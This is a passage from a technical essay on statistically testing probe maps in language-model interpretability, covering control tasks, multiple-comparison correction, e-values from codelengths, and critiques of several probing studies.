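| Test against chance, then BH | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| Test against the control | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | 3 |
| Test against the control, then BH | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | none |

Explaining away one property can also change the result for another. If the sentiment cells had remained positive, nine cells would have passed and the BH cut-off would have been 0.0375, high enough for figurative use, in the row below, to pass at 0.023.

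An adjusted p-value of 0.055 is not evidence that layer 3 lacks information about figurative use. The researcher can test that one cell again on new documents, without correcting for the other 11. If the true gap is 4 points, a test on 200 new documents would give a p-value below 0.05 about 88% of the time.

For the surviving row, she reports the following. The codelengths are for 4,000 training labels, which would take 4,000 bits with the uniform code.

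| Noun or verb | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, with 95% margin of error | 8 ± 4 | 22 ± 4 | 27 ± 4 | 26 ± 4 |
| Accuracy with random weights | 69 | 68 | 67 | 66 |
| Codelength, real labels | 3,680 | 2,800 | 2,400 | 2,600 |
| Codelength, control labels | 3,880 | 3,880 | 3,900 | 3,920 |

Layer 1 passes every test, but the trained network is only one point better there than a network with random weights. Training seems to have added something only from layer 2 onwards. Li and colleagues found that control accuracy also depends on the network's weights, so the random-weight map should have its own control accuracies.

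### Why a gap in bits or points is not a test

Selectivity and codelength are effect sizes. A selectivity of 8 points could come from 100 test words or 100,000, and the number alone doesn't show whether another sample would give the same result.

A saving in bits can be converted into an e-value when both codes describe the same labels and one of them uses the correct null probabilities. The quantity 2ᴰ, where D is the control codelength minus the real codelength, is not an e-value, because the two codes describe different labels and their ratio is therefore not a likelihood ratio. If the null hypothesis is true, the real labels are one more shuffle, and D is as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose D is always either +10 or −10 bits. The average of 2ᴰ is then (1,024 + 0.001)/2, or about 512, but an e-value may average at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The average of 2ᴰ exceeds 1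 whenever D varies at all.

With K control shuffles, a valid e-value is

E = (K + 1) × 2^(−L₀) / (2^(−L₀) + 2^(−L₁) + … + 2^(−L_K)),

where L₀ is the codelength of the real labels and L₁ to L_K are those of the shuffled labels. If the real labels are one more shuffle, each of the K + 1 terms makes up the same share of the sum on average, so E averages 1. It can never exceed K + 1. On the map of 12 cells, e-BH needs an e-value of 60 from each cell to declare four positive, which takes at least 59 shuffles, however many bits the real code saves. A paired test on each document's cross-entropy is usually more practical.

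### A map with a selectivity threshold

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, applied a control to a large probe map. The study covers 12 small tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf first tried to read the answers with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier layer's activations. This failed in ten of the 72 task-model combinations, even though Nadaf could make the model perform the task by adding a vector to its activations.

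Nadaf trained MLP probes at every other layer to test whether the answers were present in a form the logit lens cannot read. A probe succeeds on an example if the right answer is among its ten highest-scoring tokens. Each real probe has a control probe, in which each input is assigned a random answer from the same task. Nadaf counts a task as decodable if the real probe succeeds on at least 10% of examples at its best layer and beats the control there by at least 5 percentage points. The paper reports 1,272 probes in total, but its breakdown lists 1,272 cells, each with a real and a control probe.

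The threshold prevented six false claims. When the task is to name an object's colour, the real probes score 82% to 88%, which would look impressive if the control didn't score 88% to 99%. There are only about eight colours, so a probe allowed ten guesses can list nearly all of them without using the input.

Nadaf concludes that no decoder in the study can recover information about colour beyond the label frequencies. This is too strong, because the logit lens finds the right colour 73% of the time in the base version of Gemma-2-9B. There are so few colours that the control probe scores close to the maximum when it is allowed ten guesses, so the real probe can hardly beat it. Counting only the first guess would make the comparison more informative.

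Nadaf's control does not measure how well a probe can memorise inputs, because no test input occurs in the training data. With this split, memorisation shows up as low accuracy on new inputs. Of 591 probes that scored at least 95% on their training data, 426 scored below 10% on new inputs. The control still helps detect probes that rely on label frequencies.

The threshold is a poor substitute for a statistical test. Each task has only 12 to 19 test inputs, each repeated in eight differently worded prompts. A single input word is therefore worth 5 to 8 points and can decide whether a task passes. Nadaf also drew only one control task for each property. For plurals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the control probe beat the real one by 9 points, which suggests how much the gaps vary by chance. Choosing the layer where the real probe does best adds further bias because it inflates only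 the real probe's score.

A paired test over inputs would separate the strong results from the weak ones. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the probe for naming a thing's category scores 94% and its control scores 17%, a gap equivalent to 13 of the 17 test inputs. Even if only those 13 inputs differed, a sign-flip test on the differences would give a p-value of 1/8,192. This would pass BH on a map of 1,272 cells if at least four cells had p-values that low.

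For capitals in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the scores are 11.8% and 0.7%, a gap equivalent to two of 18 countries. Nadaf counts this as one of five cases in which the MLP found information that the logit lens had missed. If the same two countries account for the whole gap, the p-value is 0.25.

### Reliability checks averaged over a benchmark

*Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that uses probes to compare language models. It has 208 datasets on grammar, meaning, reasoning and the structure of texts, and the researchers ran it on 59 models. They trained linear probes only on each model's last layer, so the map has one row per dataset, one column per model and 12,272 cells. They ran each probe with five random seeds, computed its compression and compared it with a control task.

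On average, scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds, compression is 1.9 and selectivity is 0.31. Waldis and colleagues conclude that the results are reliable. These averages make it unlikely that the benchmark as a whole measures nothing, but many individual cells could still have zero selectivity. To tell whether a particular model represents negation, a reader needs the selectivity for that cell and its margin of error.

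They also report that datasets with higher probe scores tend to have higher selectivity, with a rank correlation of 0.65, and take this as strong evidence that the scores are reliable. But if control scores differ little between datasets, probe scores and selectivity will rise together regardless of what the probes have learned. The correlation between probe scores and compression, 0.64, is more informative, though a probe that predicts labels well will usually compress them well too.

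Waldis and colleagues measured selectivity only for models with 10 to 200 million parameters, to save computing time. The benchmark therefore lacks this check for larger models, whose longer representations give a linear probe more weights and more capacity to memorise. Running the 208 probes on a model with 70 billion parameters took two days, so 20 control tasks for every dataset could take around 40 days. Their reduced version of the benchmark takes about 3% of the computation and would make such controls practical.

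### Studies that combine some of the steps

A limited search found no study that tests every cell of a probe map against a control for a named rival explanation and then corrects the p-values. Li and Kim corrected 1,600 tests in their map of grammaticality probes, but their shuffled labels control only for chance.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, all 50 main probes score higher than controls that keep the success rate at each position. If position explained every result, this would be very unlikely unless the differences between probes and controls depended strongly on each other. This is good evidence that something besides position matters in at least some tasks, but identifying those tasks would require testing each probe and correcting for multiple comparisons.

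*Readable, Faithful, Used* carries out both steps for an experiment that replaces activations, not for a probe map. To make the comparison with the random-layer control fair, the researchers ran 33 copies of each prompt together, one for each layer and one for the control. A probe map could use the same design, with control probes in place of the random layer.

*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) combines a demanding null hypothesis with correction in models of DNA sequences. It tests whether a unit or cluster of units carries information about a difference between classes beyond what the rest of the layer contains. Testing units one at a time, without accounting for the others, also selected shortcuts with no information of their own. The procedure limits the chance of any false positive within a layer. The paper leaves FDR control,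 and a joint test of all layers that uses their dependence, to future work.

### What a surviving cell does not show

A cell that beats its control after correction contains information that the chosen rival explanation cannot account for, though another rival might. Basu and colleagues trained linear probes to separate hazardous from harmless messages in Qwen 2.5 7B, and the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.98. The source of a message is an obvious rival explanation, because knowing only whether the physician had written it could give an AUROC of about 0.83.

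The source alone cannot explain the result. Even if the probe ranked every hazard from one source above every harmless message from the other, an AUROC of 0.98 would require it to rank about 94% of same-source pairs correctly too. It could still do this by relying on particular words. Braun argues that when a property separates two sets of texts, the controls should include the strongest classifier researchers can build from the surface differences between them. A classifier based on word counts would be a natural first control here.

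Even when every rival explanation for a probe's accuracy has been excluded, the model may not use the information the probe finds. Qwen's written answers identified only 45% of the hazards. The paper subtracts this from the probe's AUROC of 98% and reports the 53-point difference as a gap between knowledge and action. The two figures are not comparable, because AUROC measures how well the probe ranks the messages, while 45% is a detection rate at one threshold. A better method of reading the answers also raised the detection rate to 73%. Some gap probably remains, but it is smaller than 53 points.

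Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by adding a vector to the activations at the probe's best layer. The vector was the average difference in activations between hazards the model had detected and hazards it had missed. At a strength of 10, it corrected 19 of the 79 misses and turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses. At a strength of 1, it corrected 5 misses and caused 5 new ones, while a random vector corrected 7 and caused 7.

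This is only indirect evidence about the probe, because the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the direction separating hazardous from harmless messages. Adding the probe's own direction would have tested more directly whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

They also set the 20 features most strongly associated with hazard to their average values in detected hazards. This corrected no misses and disrupted no correct detections. Changing random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak. *Readable, Faithful, Used* also cautions that if the same information is present at many layers, changing it at one layer may have no effect even though the model uses it.

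Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, asked whether models with better syntax probes have better grammar. They trained three kinds of linear probe to recover a sentence's dependency tree from the activations of 32 models. They then measured how often each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a slightly different ungrammatical one. None of the three probes significantly predicted the models' overall accuracy, and the best explained about 5% of the variation between models.

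They also tested 13 grammatical phenomena separately, with Holm's correction. Only agreement between a pronoun such as "herself" and the noun it refers to was significantly related to probe scores, and only for two of the three probes. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this result is spurious, partly because a control probe trained to recover similarities in word meaning significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. But irregular forms are a different phenomenon, and adding the control probe to the analysis of pronoun agreement hardly changed the relation with the syntax probes. A better reason for doubt is that most models were nearly perfect on pronoun agreement, which left little variation to explain.

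With only 32 models, most of them fairly close in overall accuracy, the study could easily have missed a moderate relation between probe score and grammar. Because it compares models without changing their activations, it also cannot show that any one model ignores the syntax in its activations. It does show that a higher probe score is a poor guide to which model has better grammar. The results within models are similar. For most models, on three of four difficult constructions, the probe's success in finding the crucial link in a sentence matched the model's success in choosing the right sentence only 40% to 60% of the time.

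*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) provides more direct evidence by tracing which parts of Gemma-2-2B contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the model's output. For the concept "reasoning", disabling the parts that contributed only to the probe's score never changed the model's most likely next token. Disabling the parts that contributed only to the output changed that token 92% of the time and barely changed the probe's score. The reasoning probe is an unusual example because it gave every test prompt a strongly negative score, as if no reasoning were present. The paper reports the same separation for its other three concepts, whose scores did not have this problem.
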